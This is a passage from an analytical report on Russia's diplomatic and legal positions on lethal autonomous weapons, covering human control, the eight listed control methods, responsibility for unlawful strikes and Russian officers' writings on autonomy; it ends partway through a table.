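The exemption also draws an odd distinction between similar weapons. Suppose two drones use the same recognition software to hunt tanks in the same area without an operator. One dives into a tank, and the other drops a bomb on it and flies home. Under the 2024 definition, only the second could be a LAWS, because the first is a munition.

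The group judges autonomy by how much choice the crew leaves to the munition. The United States (2020) had made a similar distinction. Its military calls a missile semi-autonomous if the missile can recognise tanks but the operator picks the tank. The same missile could count as autonomous if it loiters over an area and finds a tank itself.

The armed ground robot is unmanned, reusable and clearly not a munition. Suppose it selects and shoots at targets by itself while an operator watches through its cameras and can stop it. Whether Russia would call it a LAWS depends on what "any involvement" means, which is unresolved. If being able to stop the robot counts as involvement, a state could take almost any robot out of the category by adding a stop button and a person to watch.

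The robot probably counts as autonomous under the group's definition, because it can complete an attack without anyone intervening, even if an operator could intervene. The Pentagon puts weapons that an operator can override in a separate "on the loop" category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Russian defence ministry's 2018 definition does not make this distinction, and it counts the robot as autonomous even if an operator drives it the whole time.

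## What does Russia accept as human control?

Russian diplomats say that humans must keep control over LAWS and other weapons with AI, but they count many things as control. These include an operator's ability to call off a strike and an inspector's checks on parts in a drone factory. All the texts that explain this come from the foreign ministry. It is unknown whether the defence ministry's 2022 Concept contains the same list or sets stricter rules for officers.

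### The rule and its wording

In 2024 Russia called human control over lethal autonomous weapons systems "an important constrainer". It said a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to step in and change the weapon's mode, including by switching it off completely. States should otherwise choose the forms and methods of control themselves and may use "means other than direct control", so nobody has to steer or command the weapon while it acts. In 2025 Russia applied the same rule to all weapons systems with AI technologies.

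In 2025 the diplomats added that a human always bears responsibility for his decisions to use force, and that control rests on "all information available at the moment this decision is made". If a weapon searches for two hours before it attacks, the human may make that decision long before the strike.

The Russian Federation's working paper of June 2026 defines human control more loosely. It states that control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control" and lists intervention as only one of several possible methods. It drops the sentence that every control system should allow intervention, and it no longer mentions the upper-level control system. The paper sets no fixed minimum of its own, but it defers to the 2025 submission, so the diplomats probably shortened Russia's position without changing it. Postnikov of the foreign ministry gave Interfax the short version in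 October.

Part of the oddity comes from translation. English uses "control" for two Russian words, *kontrol'*, which is closer to checking or oversight, and *upravlenie*, which means steering, managing or commanding. The Russian Federation's 2019 paper, printed in both languages, uses *kontrol'* for the human control that Russia wants and *upravlenie* for the weapon's control system. Postnikov said that human *kontrol'* need not take the form of direct *upravlenie*. This is nearly a truism in Russian, since one can oversee a thing without steering it, but it sounds like a loophole in English. Even the Russian wording doesn't specify how much oversight is enough.

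### Eight methods

The diplomats listed the same eight methods in 2024, 2025 and June 2026. They did not say who should apply each method or when, so most of the table below is inference.

| Method | Who acts | When | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliability and fault tolerance | Designers and engineers | During development | Accidents and wrong strikes that come from broken sensors or faulty code |
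| Limits on types of targets | Programmers and mission planners | Before launch | Attacks on anything outside the permitted types, if the software can tell |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Mission planners and commanders | Before launch | Attacks at the wrong time or place, or in large numbers |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | An operator or the upper-level control system | During the mission | A wrong strike that someone or something notices in time |
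| Tests in real operating conditions | Test engineers and soldiers | Before service, ideally again after changes | Failures that show up only in smoke, mud or jamming |
| Admitting only trained people to operate the weapon | Instructors and commanders | Before the mission | Wrong settings and careless launches |
| Control over production | Factory inspectors | During manufacture | Defective parts |
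| Control over dismantling and disposal | Depot staff | At the end of service | Accidents with old weapons, theft and reuse |

Timely intervention is the only method in which a person acts during the attack. People set the limits on targets, time and area beforehand, and the machine has to stay within them during the attack.

Reliability mainly helps prevent accidents. A reliable drone follows the instructions of its makers and users, including bad ones. Tests show only how a weapon behaves in the conditions the testers thought of, and AI adds a further problem because retraining the software after a test partly changes the weapon. The diplomats do recommend tests at every stage of a weapon's life, but in a separate list of measures to reduce risk.

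The two kinds of limits are the most promising items on Russia's list. In 2021 the Russian Federation wrote that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make LAWS more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. Critics agree, and want to make some of these limits compulsory. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon might hit the bus after it has returned to civilian use. A tank does not change back in this way, so the ICRC proposes limiting targets to those that are military by nature. Russia's list also includes limits on targets, but a state may choose not to apply them.

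Training keeps people who do not understand a weapon from using it, but it does not stop an operator who understands it well from launching it at the wrong people.

Inspecting factories and dismantling old drones are *kontrol'* in the ordinary sense of quality control. Both are worth doing, but they have very little to do with who decides on a strike. (The 2024 and 2025 English translations have "presorting" where the 2026 one has "disassembly", which makes more sense.) The diplomats neither ranked the eight methods nor said how many a state must use. Without the separate sentence on intervention, a state could claim to have ensured human control just by inspecting its factories and properly dismantling its old drones.

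### The upper-level control system

Russia's position on human control therefore depends mostly on that sentence on intervention, which says that either a human operator or the upper-level control system should be able to step in. None of the Russian papers defines "upper-level control system" (*sistema upravleniya verkhnego urovnya* in the 2019 original).

It may just mean a higher headquarters. *Sistema upravleniya* can refer to a whole command arrangement, with its staffs, command posts, radios and computers. On this reading, a battalion command post could recall a drone whose own crew had lost contact with it or come under fire. Gerald Mako seems to understand it this way in his Lieber Institute article, where he writes that final decisions to engage remain with a human commander, "consistent with Russia's insistence on upper-level oversight".

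The phrase "upper-level control system" could equally describe a computer. An engineer might use it for a program that coordinates twenty drones, and call each drone's autopilot the lower-level system. The Russian diplomats offer it as an alternative to a human operator, so they may have meant something other than a second human. If they had meant a second human, they could more easily have written "an operator or a superior officer".

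Russian researchers are interested in machines that manage other machines. In *Стая беспилотных летательных аппаратов как многоагентная система*, V. K. Abrosimov (2025), of a Moscow research centre for advanced weapons, models a flock of drones as software agents that negotiate which of them takes each target, which one leads and how the group should reorganise. A leader chosen this way might count as an upper-level control system for the other drones. This is one researcher's model and isn't evidence of policy, but it shows that an automatic upper-level system is not far-fetched.

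It is unclear from the text whether the supervisor must be a person. The diplomats introduce the clause as a means to human control, which would be a strange way to describe one computer supervising another. But they also accept as human control many things that people set up in advance and then leave alone. By that logic, a supervising program would qualify if people had designed and tested it.

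Such a program could shut a drone down as soon as it left its permitted area, faster than any operator could, and few critics would object. But the clause covers *any* change of mode, with deactivation as one example, and some changes give a weapon more freedom. If jamming cut off half the crews of a swarm, the wording would also permit the program to switch all the drones from waiting for approval to attacking on their own. Other delegations could usefully ask Russia whether the upper-level system may ever loosen a weapon's restrictions without a person's consent.

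### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose a crew launches an armed drone with one warhead at 10:00. It may search an area of 20 by 10 km for two hours and attack only military vehicles, which it recognises with AI software. The crew can watch through its camera and call it off. At 10:20 jamming permanently cuts the radio link, and at 11:30 the software classifies a vehicle as military and the drone dives to attack it. The numbers in this example are assumptions. Russia would probably not call this drone a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), because it is a munition, but the methods of 2025 and 2026 apply to weapons with AI in general.

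Most of the eight methods survive in some form:

- The two-hour limit holds as long as the drone's clock works.
- The limit on area holds only if the drone still knows where it is. An enemy who jams its radio may well jam satellite navigation too.
- The limit on scale holds completely, because one warhead can make at most one wrong strike.
- The limit on target types is still in the software and is exactly as good as the software. It may also let through a military ambulance, which is a military vehicle that IHL protects, unless the planners thought to exclude it.
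- Engineers, testers, inspectors and instructors finished their work before the launch, and it still helps if they prepared for jamming.
- Disposal matters only if the warhead fails to explode and somebody has to deal with it.

If the drone loses its link, the operator can no longer intervene, and neither can a command post that depends on the same link. But if the upper-level control system is a program on board the drone, it keeps working, and Russia's condition on intervention is arguably still met even though nobody is watching.

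The remaining limits can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. If 100 civilian vehicles pass under the camera, the software mistakes one in a hundred for a military vehicle, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The drone will attack the misidentified vehicle unless it has found a real military one first. If the planner picks an area with only five civilian vehicles, the chance of a mistake with the same software falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. So Russia has a point when it says that people can exercise control without touching the weapon after launch. Mako summarises the Russian view as being that commanders keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort. In this example they cannot abort, so the planning has to be good enough on its own.

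Plans go out of date, and seventy minutes pass between the last contact and the strike. A bus travelling at 60 km/h can cover the length of the area in twenty minutes, and one that was 50 km outside it at 10:20 could be well inside by 11:30. The crew had no information about that bus when it decided to launch.

If the drone may attack without approval, the last human decision was the launch at 10:00. One could also argue for 10:20, the last moment the crew could have recalled it, but leaving a drone alone is not much of a decision, especially if nobody expected the jamming. Nobody chose the vehicle; in the terms the chair of the Geneva group used in September, according to the United Nations transcript, the crew had set a class of targets and the drone chose within it.

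If the drone needed approval for each attack, or flew home when it lost contact, there would be no strike after 10:20. The most important human decision here is therefore what the drone should do without a link, and somebody probably made it at a desk, perhaps years before the launch. In its papers, Russia recommends fault tolerance but does not specify whether a weapon that loses contact should turn back, hold its fire or carry on.

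### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Supporters of "meaningful human control" want people to have real influence over each use of force, and many of them would say that nobody had that influence at 11:30. Russia rejects the term. In 2021 its diplomats said that "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" were "generally not relevant to the law", and warned that both terms could politicise the talks. They repeated this in 2024. In 2025 they also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is close to the wording in the Geneva group's drafts, and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

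Each paper covers these objections in a sentence or two. The diplomats give fuller reasons when they criticise the Western idea of "responsible" military AI. In the June 2026 paper, they complain that its standards are subjective and that nobody has settled who judges a state's conduct or by which criteria. They probably have the same worry about "meaningful". A rival government could declare that Russian control was not meaningful, and Russia would have no agreed test to prove otherwise.

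They may have another reason, which they do not connect with the term. In 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2025 they claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, his mental or physical state, and his "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Anyone who sees the operator mainly as a source of mistakes has little reason to want him more involved. But it is strange to include moral attitudes on that list, because an operator's hatreds may lead him to kill civilians, but his conscience may also stop him, and a machine has no conscience.

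Opponents answer the legal objection by starting from duties that everybody accepts. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC tied its guiding principle for a treaty to distinction, proportionality and precautions, and wanted it to apply even if the treaty did not explicitly require "human control". On this view, a treaty can omit the phrase, but the people who use a weapon must be able to anticipate and limit its effects to carry out those duties. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC described realistic testing and adequately predictable, reliable targeting functions as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful".

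Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), on the accountability part of the Geneva draft, also argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The campaign's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) quotes the UN Secretary-General as calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". Russia's standing reply is that principles of humanity and the public conscience cannot by themselves justify a ban or restriction.

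Russia correctly says that "meaningful human control" does not appear in the treaties on IHL, but neither does "human control", which Russia accepts. In 2024 its diplomats listed restrictions that they say IHL already contains, including that a person who plans the operation decides whether and how to use LAWS. So they agree that the law requires a human decision, but they place it at the planning stage, which can be an hour and a half before the weapon strikes. Their opponents want human judgement to extend closer to the strike. Russia's complaint about subjective terms is also weak, because its own diplomats ask for "timely" intervention and want the official who orders a weapon's use to have "adequate" knowledge.

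The opponents' case also has limits, because control close to the strike does not make an attack lawful. Mako points out that Russian crews in Ukraine have kept real-time control of drones through fibre-optic cables and used them to hunt civilians. Russia is also not the only state to resist constant supervision. Turkey told the Geneva group in September that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A supporter of meaningful control could accept that if the limits on time, area and targets were tight enough. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone outside the state can decide how tight those limits must be.

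### Reliability as a method and as a standard

Russia's 2025 submission lists "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among its methods of control. A few lines later, Russia's diplomats call it inappropriate to bring "reliability" into the discussion. In June 2026 they praised reliability as one of AI's advantages, rejected it as a subjective category and recommended increasing it.

One can reconcile these statements by separating an engineering aim from a legal test. Under the method, each state makes its weapons more reliable and decides for itself when to stop. If engineers raise the share of vehicles that a drone identifies correctly from 80% to 85%, they have done all that the list requires. A standard would have to specify whether 85% was enough. Other governments could then ask for the figure, which Russia presumably wants to avoid.

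This explanation makes the position consistent, but it undermines the argument that reliability has no relation to law. In 2021 the same ministry wrote that making a weapon more predictable helps it comply with IHL. If so, a lack of predictability can at some point make a weapon unlawful, and where that point lies is a legal question. Russia could fairly answer that the ICRC hasn't identified that point either, since "adequately predictable and reliable" sets no numerical threshold.

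The eight methods do not include traceability or explainability. None of them requires a drone to record what its camera saw or why its software mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

### Monitoring without direct control

In 2024 and 2025 the diplomats also listed measures that could reduce the risks of these weapons, including "continuous operator monitoring", in which the operator can order an emergency end to the mission. This sounds much stricter than the rule that control need not be direct.

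There is no contradiction while the link to the drone works, because an operator who watches the drone and can stop it is on the loop, monitoring it without steering it. The conflict begins when the link fails. In the example, nobody could monitor the drone after 10:20, so a state that took the measure seriously would have to design the drone to stop when it lost contact, while a state that relied on the limits alone could let it continue. Russia's papers allow both, because they present the measure as one that states *could* adopt and leave the form of control to each state.

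Continuous monitoring can also become a formality. If one operator watches twenty drones and each shows him two possible targets a minute, he has a second and a half for each target, so he can hardly judge any of them even though he is monitoring continuously. Russia's papers do not specify how many weapons one person may watch or how long he must have to react.

The same list includes giving priority to using AI to gather and process information that supports military decisions, a cautious idea that has attracted little notice. An army that followed it would use AI more to support commanders and less in weapons that attack on their own. The June 2026 paper repeats neither this idea nor continuous monitoring. It refers instead to the control methods and the UN Secretary-General's suggestions as ways to reduce risk.

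### Nuclear weapons

Russia uses much firmer language about nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026 it submitted a national report to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The newspaper Kommersant (2026) attributes the report to the foreign ministry, so both positions come from the same ministry. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, gives the passage in English. In it, Russia states that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and that it continuously ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in this field, including strict control by the country's top leaders. It calls this "an absolute constant" that technological progress does not alter.

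The ministry considers the terms "human involvement" and "judgement" unsuitable for discussion when they appear in other states' proposals on other weapons. Here it uses both terms itself, at least in English. It also names the person who decides and treats the arrangement as permanent, whereas its rule for conventional weapons lets each state choose another form of control for each system.

There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and made by one leader, and a mistake could kill millions. An army at war may make thousands of strikes a week, and requiring a person to judge each one would slow it down and leave it vulnerable to jamming. But the nuclear passage shows that the diplomats can give human judgement a definite meaning when they want to, which makes it harder to believe their claim that such words only politicise a discussion.

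Russia may object less to the wording than to rules set by others. The nuclear passage is a declaration about Russia's own practice and includes no test that outsiders could apply. According to Strategic Simplicity, the United States, Britain and France made a similar statement in 2022, as did China and the United States in 2024, but Russia apparently had not done so before. Yet in the autumn of 2025, Russia and the other nuclear powers opposed a Mexican-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. Russia also gave little prominence to its new sentence at the conference. The sentence does not appear in Belousov (2026), *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, the speech on nuclear disarmament that the ambassador (not the defence minister) gave on 5 May.

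The passage also does not cover what software may do before the president decides. Kommersant cites a *Foreign Affairs* article warning that AI could already mislead the people who make these decisions into seeing a nonexistent threat. A president who relied on such a false alarm would still be making the decision himself, as the national report promises.

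## Who answers for an unlawful strike by an AI weapon?

In 2025 Russia told the UN that responsibility for using a non-nuclear weapon with AI rests with the official who assigns its mission and orders its use. For nuclear weapons, Russia names the president as the person who decides. The wording on AI weapons comes from the foreign ministry. As far as outsiders know, the defence ministry has published no order that repeats it, and it is unclear whether the 2022 Concept contains it.

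### The official who gives the order

This rule comes with a statement that the official should have "adequate knowledge and skills" relating to how the weapon functions, and should decide whether to use it and plan how. A second statement makes states and individuals, expressly including developers and manufacturers, also answerable under international law for their own decisions to develop and use these weapons. Russia had applied nearly the same wording to LAWS in 2021. It did not restate the rule in the working paper it submitted in June 2026, but wrote that legal limits on warfare "apply to humans rather than to machines".

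The rule is easy to apply to a captain who picks the area, chooses the drone and orders the launch. In a larger unit, a brigade staff may assign the mission, a battalion commander may order the launch and a sergeant may enter the target types. The rule refers to only one "official", so it is unclear which of them that would be, and it does not mention the operator.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* (2021), a journal article with no binding force, takes a slightly different position. It would hold responsible whoever operates the system or "programs" it and gives the order to use it, which might include the sergeant. Its authors Ivanov and Korzhenyak work at the foreign ministry's university, and their co-author, Ekaterina Lapikhina, works at the ministry itself.

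The Russian papers also do not specify what they mean by "responsibility". The official might be guilty of a crime, face a reprimand, owe the victims money or just have to explain himself, and the law requires different proof for each.

### What a prosecutor would have to work with

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. An official who launches a drone without asking what its software tends to misidentify may therefore violate IHL, but that alone does not make him a criminal. Under Article 85, attacking civilians is a grave breach, roughly a war crime, if done wilfully. Lawyers usually read "wilfully" as including recklessness, where a person sees the danger and accepts it, but not ordinary carelessness.

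Command responsibility, in Articles 86 and 87, is a separate basis for holding a superior responsible. He can answer for a subordinate's breach if he knew about it, or had information from which he should have concluded it was coming, and did not do what he could to prevent or punish it. This fits a commander whose crews hunt ambulances much better than one whose drone hits an ambulance, because a drone is not a subordinate. The official in Russia's rule also gave the order himself, so he would answer for his own act, and command responsibility would not be needed.

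Alexander Evseev (2025), an international lawyer at the Russian State University of Justice, finds a similar problem in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which Russia has not joined. The article makes commanders answer for crimes by "forces" under their control. Evseev's paper, *"Beautiful future"? Artificial intelligence and international crimes*, cites the German scholar Thomas Weigend, who doubts that lifeless weapons count as forces. Weigend would add a clause making commanders liable if they could foresee that an autonomous weapon was about to seriously harm people or objects that IHL protects.

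In Russian criminal law, the main provision is Article 356 of the Criminal Code. It covers cruel treatment of civilians and the use of means and methods of warfare that Russia's treaties prohibit. Its long-standing wording does not mention carelessness, which under the code's general rules means that prosecutors must prove intent. Intent includes foreseeing harm and consciously letting it happen. Article 349, on breaking the rules for handling weapons with grave results, does cover carelessness, but there has to be a rule to break. Under Article 42, the person who gave an unlawful order is liable, and the subordinate is not unless he knew that it was unlawful. The code has had no separate article on command responsibility. (Russia has amended the code repeatedly during the war, so anyone relying on these articles should check the current text.)

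The armed forces' instructions, which Russia says cover new types of weapons, might fill some of the gaps. The best known is a manual on international humanitarian law that the defence minister approved in 2001, long before weapons like these. It is unclear whether the manual still applies in that form or whether the ministry has added anything about AI.

### What Russia discloses about its weapons reviews

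An Article 36 review happens before any strike and should reveal flaws such as software that cannot recognise ambulances. In 2021 the Russian Federation claimed to comply fully with Article 36 through a "nationwide system" for monitoring compliance. It did not identify the body that carries out the reviews, the tests that body uses, or any weapon it has reviewed or rejected.

Later papers add arguments but no details. In 2024 Russia wrote that states regulate these reviews well at the national level, so a universal mandatory procedure is unnecessary. It was willing to exchange good practice voluntarily, as far as national security and trade secrets allowed. In June 2026 the diplomats said Article 36 had "particular significance" among the rules that reduce the risks of new weapons, and praised its flexibility.

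Ivanov and Korzhenyak are more critical of the article. They conclude that it offers "extremely limited opportunities" to prevent the creation of new weapons and requires no reporting or verification. It also leaves unclear whether a modernised weapon needs a review, which matters a great deal for AI. If engineers retrain a drone's recognition software every month, the drone may behave quite differently but legally remain the same weapon. In their view, a state that acquires an obviously indiscriminate weapon has only prepared for a violation and has not yet committed one. On that reading, the safeguard that Russian diplomats rely on most could fail completely before anyone had broken the law.

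Russia is right that the article imposes no duty to publish, but a government can keep its results secret and still disclose which office does the reviews and whether software updates trigger a new one.

### Colonel Glukhov's complaint

The bluntest account of the legal gaps comes from a military lawyer, Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, who was writing as an individual officer. His article on the legal regulation of military AI appeared in *Voennaya Mysl* in August 2022, and CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) contains a full translation.

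Glukhov's main claim is that Russia had no special rules for AI and robots in war. He wrote that the state described the use of handguns in more detail than the use of smart machines. He added that non-secret rules were especially scarce, so secret ones may exist. The national AI strategy of 2019 promised legislation, but he read this as mostly concerning civil matters such as ownership and compensation. Nobody had defined when members of a military organisation are criminally liable for harm done by a military robot.

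He concluded from this that if no rule governs the use of AI weapons, nobody can violate one, and without a violation there is no liability. He cited Article 54 of the constitution, under which nobody is liable for an act that was not an offence at the time.

This goes too far, because IHL protects an ambulance against every kind of weapon, and Glukhov acknowledged that general rules on weapons and on liability for harm exist. But he has a point about carelessness. To convict an officer of mishandling a weapon, a court needs to know what proper handling would have been, and no one seems to have published such a standard for AI weapons.

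His second concern is software that learns. He distinguished AI from ordinary automation by its ability to go beyond its original algorithm, and noted that the national strategy's own definition includes self-learning. A program that rewrites itself will after a while differ from what its makers delivered. The developer then cannot answer for it, he argued, and the operator cannot fully control a machine whose rules of behaviour he does not know. (Many deployed recognition systems do not learn in the field, so this applies to fewer weapons than he implied. The Russian robots he described, the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta, had operators controlling them in real time from 1.5 km away.)

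He stated plainly in the ministry's journal that neither international nor Russian law requires a person to take part when a robot kills, whether by "pulling the trigger" or by approving the decision. This is compatible with the diplomats' later position, which puts the human decision at the planning stage.

Glukhov wanted the state to write rules on these matters:

- the military activities in which AI is acceptable, and a list of situations in which a person must make the significant decisions;
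- the weapons that may never have AI, because only a person may pull the trigger;
- the rights, duties and responsibility of officials who use AI, to keep them from committing war crimes with it;
- when AI may act without approval, for example against a missile or drone approaching a command post, and whether it may ever do so in an attack or with cyber weapons;
- how to divide authority and responsibility when AI prepares a decision and a human approves it;
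- how to supervise AI and supply objective information about its actions to its owner or to inspectors;
- when a machine must stop, such as when it sees a white flag, raised hands, a wounded soldier or a non-combatant;
- who may own and use military AI;
- how the state, the command and the manufacturer share liability to third parties, including for cyberattacks and for technical failures that the operator did not cause.

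Glukhov feared that an operator who just presses the button the software recommends would be reduced to "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He therefore wanted the rules to define when an operator may disagree with the AI without legal consequences. Without such a rule, operators have an incentive to approve whatever the software recommends, because they can blame it if a recommendation is wrong but may have to explain why the enemy escaped if they reject a correct one.

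Glukhov also pointed to a 2021 amendment to the federal weapons law that classed weapons as a "source of increased danger". Under Russian civil law, owners of such sources generally have to pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. The weapons law doesn't cover most military weapons, but Glukhov took the amendment as a sign of where legislation was heading. It suggests a way to compensate victims without first establishing who was at fault.

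### Did anyone adopt his proposals?

There is no public sign that his proposals were adopted. The closest match to his third item is the rule that the ordering official must understand the weapon, but Russian diplomats had already put that rule in their 2021 paper, so it cannot have come from him. His sixth item called for objective information about what the AI does, but in 2025 and 2026 the diplomats opposed bringing traceability and explainability into the international talks.

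Other Russian lawyers continued to describe similar gaps. *Государственное управление и регуляторное пространство в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2022), an article on AI in public administration, concludes that Russia had plenty of concepts, plans and standards for AI but no binding regulation. *Вопросы юридической ответственности при использовании искусственного интеллекта в управлении боевыми действиями* (2024) proposes new legislation on AI that helps direct combat and on compensating non-combatants harmed by robots acting alone. The proposal is only modest evidence of a gap, since an author may propose new laws where some already exist.

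The 2022 Concept could contain some of what Glukhov, a military lawyer, wanted. He wrote in the ministry's own journal that same year that it was necessary to begin developing a concept for military AI "today". Either the Concept did not exist yet when he was writing, or he did not know about it or could not mention it.

### An ambulance mistaken for an army truck

In an invented example, a major orders a drone sent to find and attack army trucks in an area behind the front. A sergeant programs the drone with the area and target type, then launches it. Before the army accepted the drone, testers showed its software 500 pictures of ambulances, and it labelled 20 of them (4%) as army trucks. After jamming cuts the radio link, the drone finds an ambulance carrying wounded soldiers, its red cross covered in mud, and destroys it.

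If **the major** had never heard of the 4% error rate, he neither intended to hit an ambulance nor accepted the risk of hitting one, so he cannot be guilty of a war crime. Prosecutors could try to prove that he was careless because he should have known the rate and could have found it out. Russia's requirement of "adequate knowledge" supports their case only if that knowledge includes error rates. If no course or manual mentioned ambulances, he has a good defence.

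If he had instead read the test report and expected three ambulances to pass under the drone's camera, he would have foreseen the danger. The chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, assuming the errors are independent. Launching anyway could well be reckless, especially if he could have excluded the hospital road from the search area but did not. The Rome Statute sets a stricter test. Evseev explains that under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he knows that it *will* occur in the ordinary course of events, and an 11.5% chance is far from that.

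A general who approves 200 such missions under the same conditions should expect about 23 of them to go wrong in this way, if no real truck turns up first. He can't know which ambulances the drones will hit, but he can be almost certain they will hit some. So the strongest proof of knowledge may be against someone far above the person who gave the order. Russia's rule applies to the general only if he counts as the official who assigned the mission.

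The sergeant knew the area and the target type, and he saw nothing after the link failed. An order to attack army trucks is not obviously unlawful, so Article 42 would probably protect him. The answer would be different if he had entered "any vehicle" as the target type to save time.

The case would be very different if the link had held and he had seen the red cross. Russian diplomats reason this way about Ukrainian crews. Speaking for Russia at the OSCE, a European security organisation, Zhdanova (2025) argued in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova* that Ukraine cannot pass off drone strikes that kill civilians as unintentional. The operators, she said, see their targets clearly on high-resolution monitors and "understand perfectly well who is being killed". That may or may not be true of the strikes she had in mind, but showing what operators saw is a sensible way to prove what they knew.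 This approach doesn't work for the drone in this case, because nobody was looking at the screen when it selected the ambulance.

**The developer** knew about the 4% result. If it told the ministry, and the ministry bought the drone anyway, the developer has a strong defence. If it hid the result, it may be liable for fraud or defective work, but holding it responsible for a war crime would require much more.

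Evseev thinks that in principle the manufacturer should answer for technical defects that lead to gross violations of IHL, and the operator for misuse on the battlefield. But he sees obstacles to holding the manufacturer responsible. Several companies, often in different countries, may have written the software, and companies cannot be tried under international criminal law, so prosecutors would have to find an individual engineer who knew enough to be held responsible. If the army had retrained the software since delivery, the engineer could use Glukhov's argument that it was no longer his program.

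A claim against **the state** does not require proof of what any individual was thinking. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The claimant still has to show that the strike violated IHL, because an honest mistake made after taking all feasible precautions may not be a violation. The test report would help the claimant a lot. It was in the state's own files, so the state could hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

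But the state also holds the report, the weapons review and whatever the drone recorded. The victims' families would need a court or commission able to hear their claim, but Russia has been outside the European human rights system since 2022.

### Can everyone be innocent?

The "responsibility gap" objection looks strong in the version where the major did not know about the defect. The sergeant saw nothing, the engineers reported the problem and the testers fired no weapon, so all of them, including the major, have a decent defence for the deaths of the people in the ambulance. Evseev calls this the "gap of impunity" and expects military commanders to use it by saying that the machine did it.

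One option is to hold the machine itself liable as an "electronic person". Evseev rejects this, citing Valery Zorkin, chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, who argued that AI has no guilty mind and owns no property from which to pay damages. Zorkin added that humans put into a machine everything it can do, so its error is its creator's error. Glukhov, also a senior Russian lawyer, agrees that a human must answer, but thinks a developer cannot answer for software that has changed itself.

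Russia's official answer is that the official who gave the order is responsible. That works for most purposes other than criminal guilt. The army can demand an explanation from the major and discipline him, and the ministry can pay the families. But the Russian Criminal Code does not allow punishment for harm that a person caused without fault, and a diplomat's submission to the UN cannot change that. Treating the major as automatically guilty would also be unfair, because other people chose the drone, accepted its 4% and perhaps never told him, and it would excuse those people.

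Requiring adequate knowledge is a better answer, if the army takes the requirement seriously. If the rules obliged the major to know the drone's error rates and made it an offence to order its use without that knowledge, prosecutors could look at his training record instead of having to show that he was willing to hit an ambulance. That would close much of the accountability gap, and Glukhov's third proposal could have led to such a rule.

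Evseev asks how a commander without a technical education can foresee what a weapon will do when even its developers sometimes cannot. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, and the question becomes why the state fielded a weapon that nobody could predict.

Innocent mistakes also happen without AI. Evseev discusses a strike that a German colonel ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on a fuel tanker the Taliban had seized. By his account, it killed 91 civilians. Before the strike, the colonel had a subordinate check with an informant at least seven times that no civilians were nearby. The European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had not violated its duty to investigate the deaths. So a human decision to strike does not guarantee that anyone is punished.

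At Kunduz, investigators could ask a colonel what he had known and whom he had called. To find out why the drone dived at an ambulance, they would need its camera images, the software version and a record of how it classified the vehicle. Russia's control methods do not require such a record. Without one, it would be hard to show even that the software had made the mistake and that the sergeant had not entered the wrong target.

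Evseev's remedy is "meaningful human control", a term the foreign ministry rejects as irrelevant to law. He thinks some form of it would tie the weapon's acts to a person a court can try. He writes that Russia may take any position it likes on autonomous weapons, but should not encourage impunity by blocking every attempt to bring their development under international control.

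## How do Russian officers reconcile autonomous weapons with a human final decision?

It is easiest to hold an officer responsible for a strike he decided on himself. The foreign ministry says that people always bear responsibility for their decisions to use force. The officers and military scientists who write about AI weapons rarely discuss who takes the final decision. They argue at length for more autonomy, then cover the human role in a sentence or leave it out, so readers have to infer from passing remarks how they reconcile the two.

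### Six articles and their authors

Six articles from 2022 to 2025 cover both command software and unmanned weapons. Some authors hold high rank, but none speaks for the defence ministry.

Two of the articles appeared in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2022, and CNA translated both. In the first, Lieutenant General Serzhantov, Major General Smolovyi and reserve Colonel Terentyev forecast future wars. (The first two names appear as "Sergeantov" and "Resin" in CNA's translation.) In the second, Lieutenant General Yeryomin and Colonel Chorny explain how the ground forces should fight small drones.

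In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Buravlev and Vetoshkin ask whether machines can replace the human mind. Both are professors with doctorates in technical sciences, and the journal that published the paper, *Armament and Economics*, lists no military rank for either.

The other three date from 2025. Godunov, Shishkov and three colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence in the Issues of Reliability and Quality of Robotics of Complex Military Systems*. Shishkov and one co-author belong to a military logistics academy in Penza, and the rest to civilian universities. Zatsarinny and Ivanov, who wrote *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, work at a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Breshenkov and Nechayev, who wrote *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence*, work at the National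 Guard's research centre. The Guard is an internal security force outside the defence ministry, but its troops also fight in Ukraine.

| Authors | What AI or automation would do | Decision reserved to a human | Main reason for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serzhantov and co-authors | Make command decisions fast and accurate | None stated | Speed |
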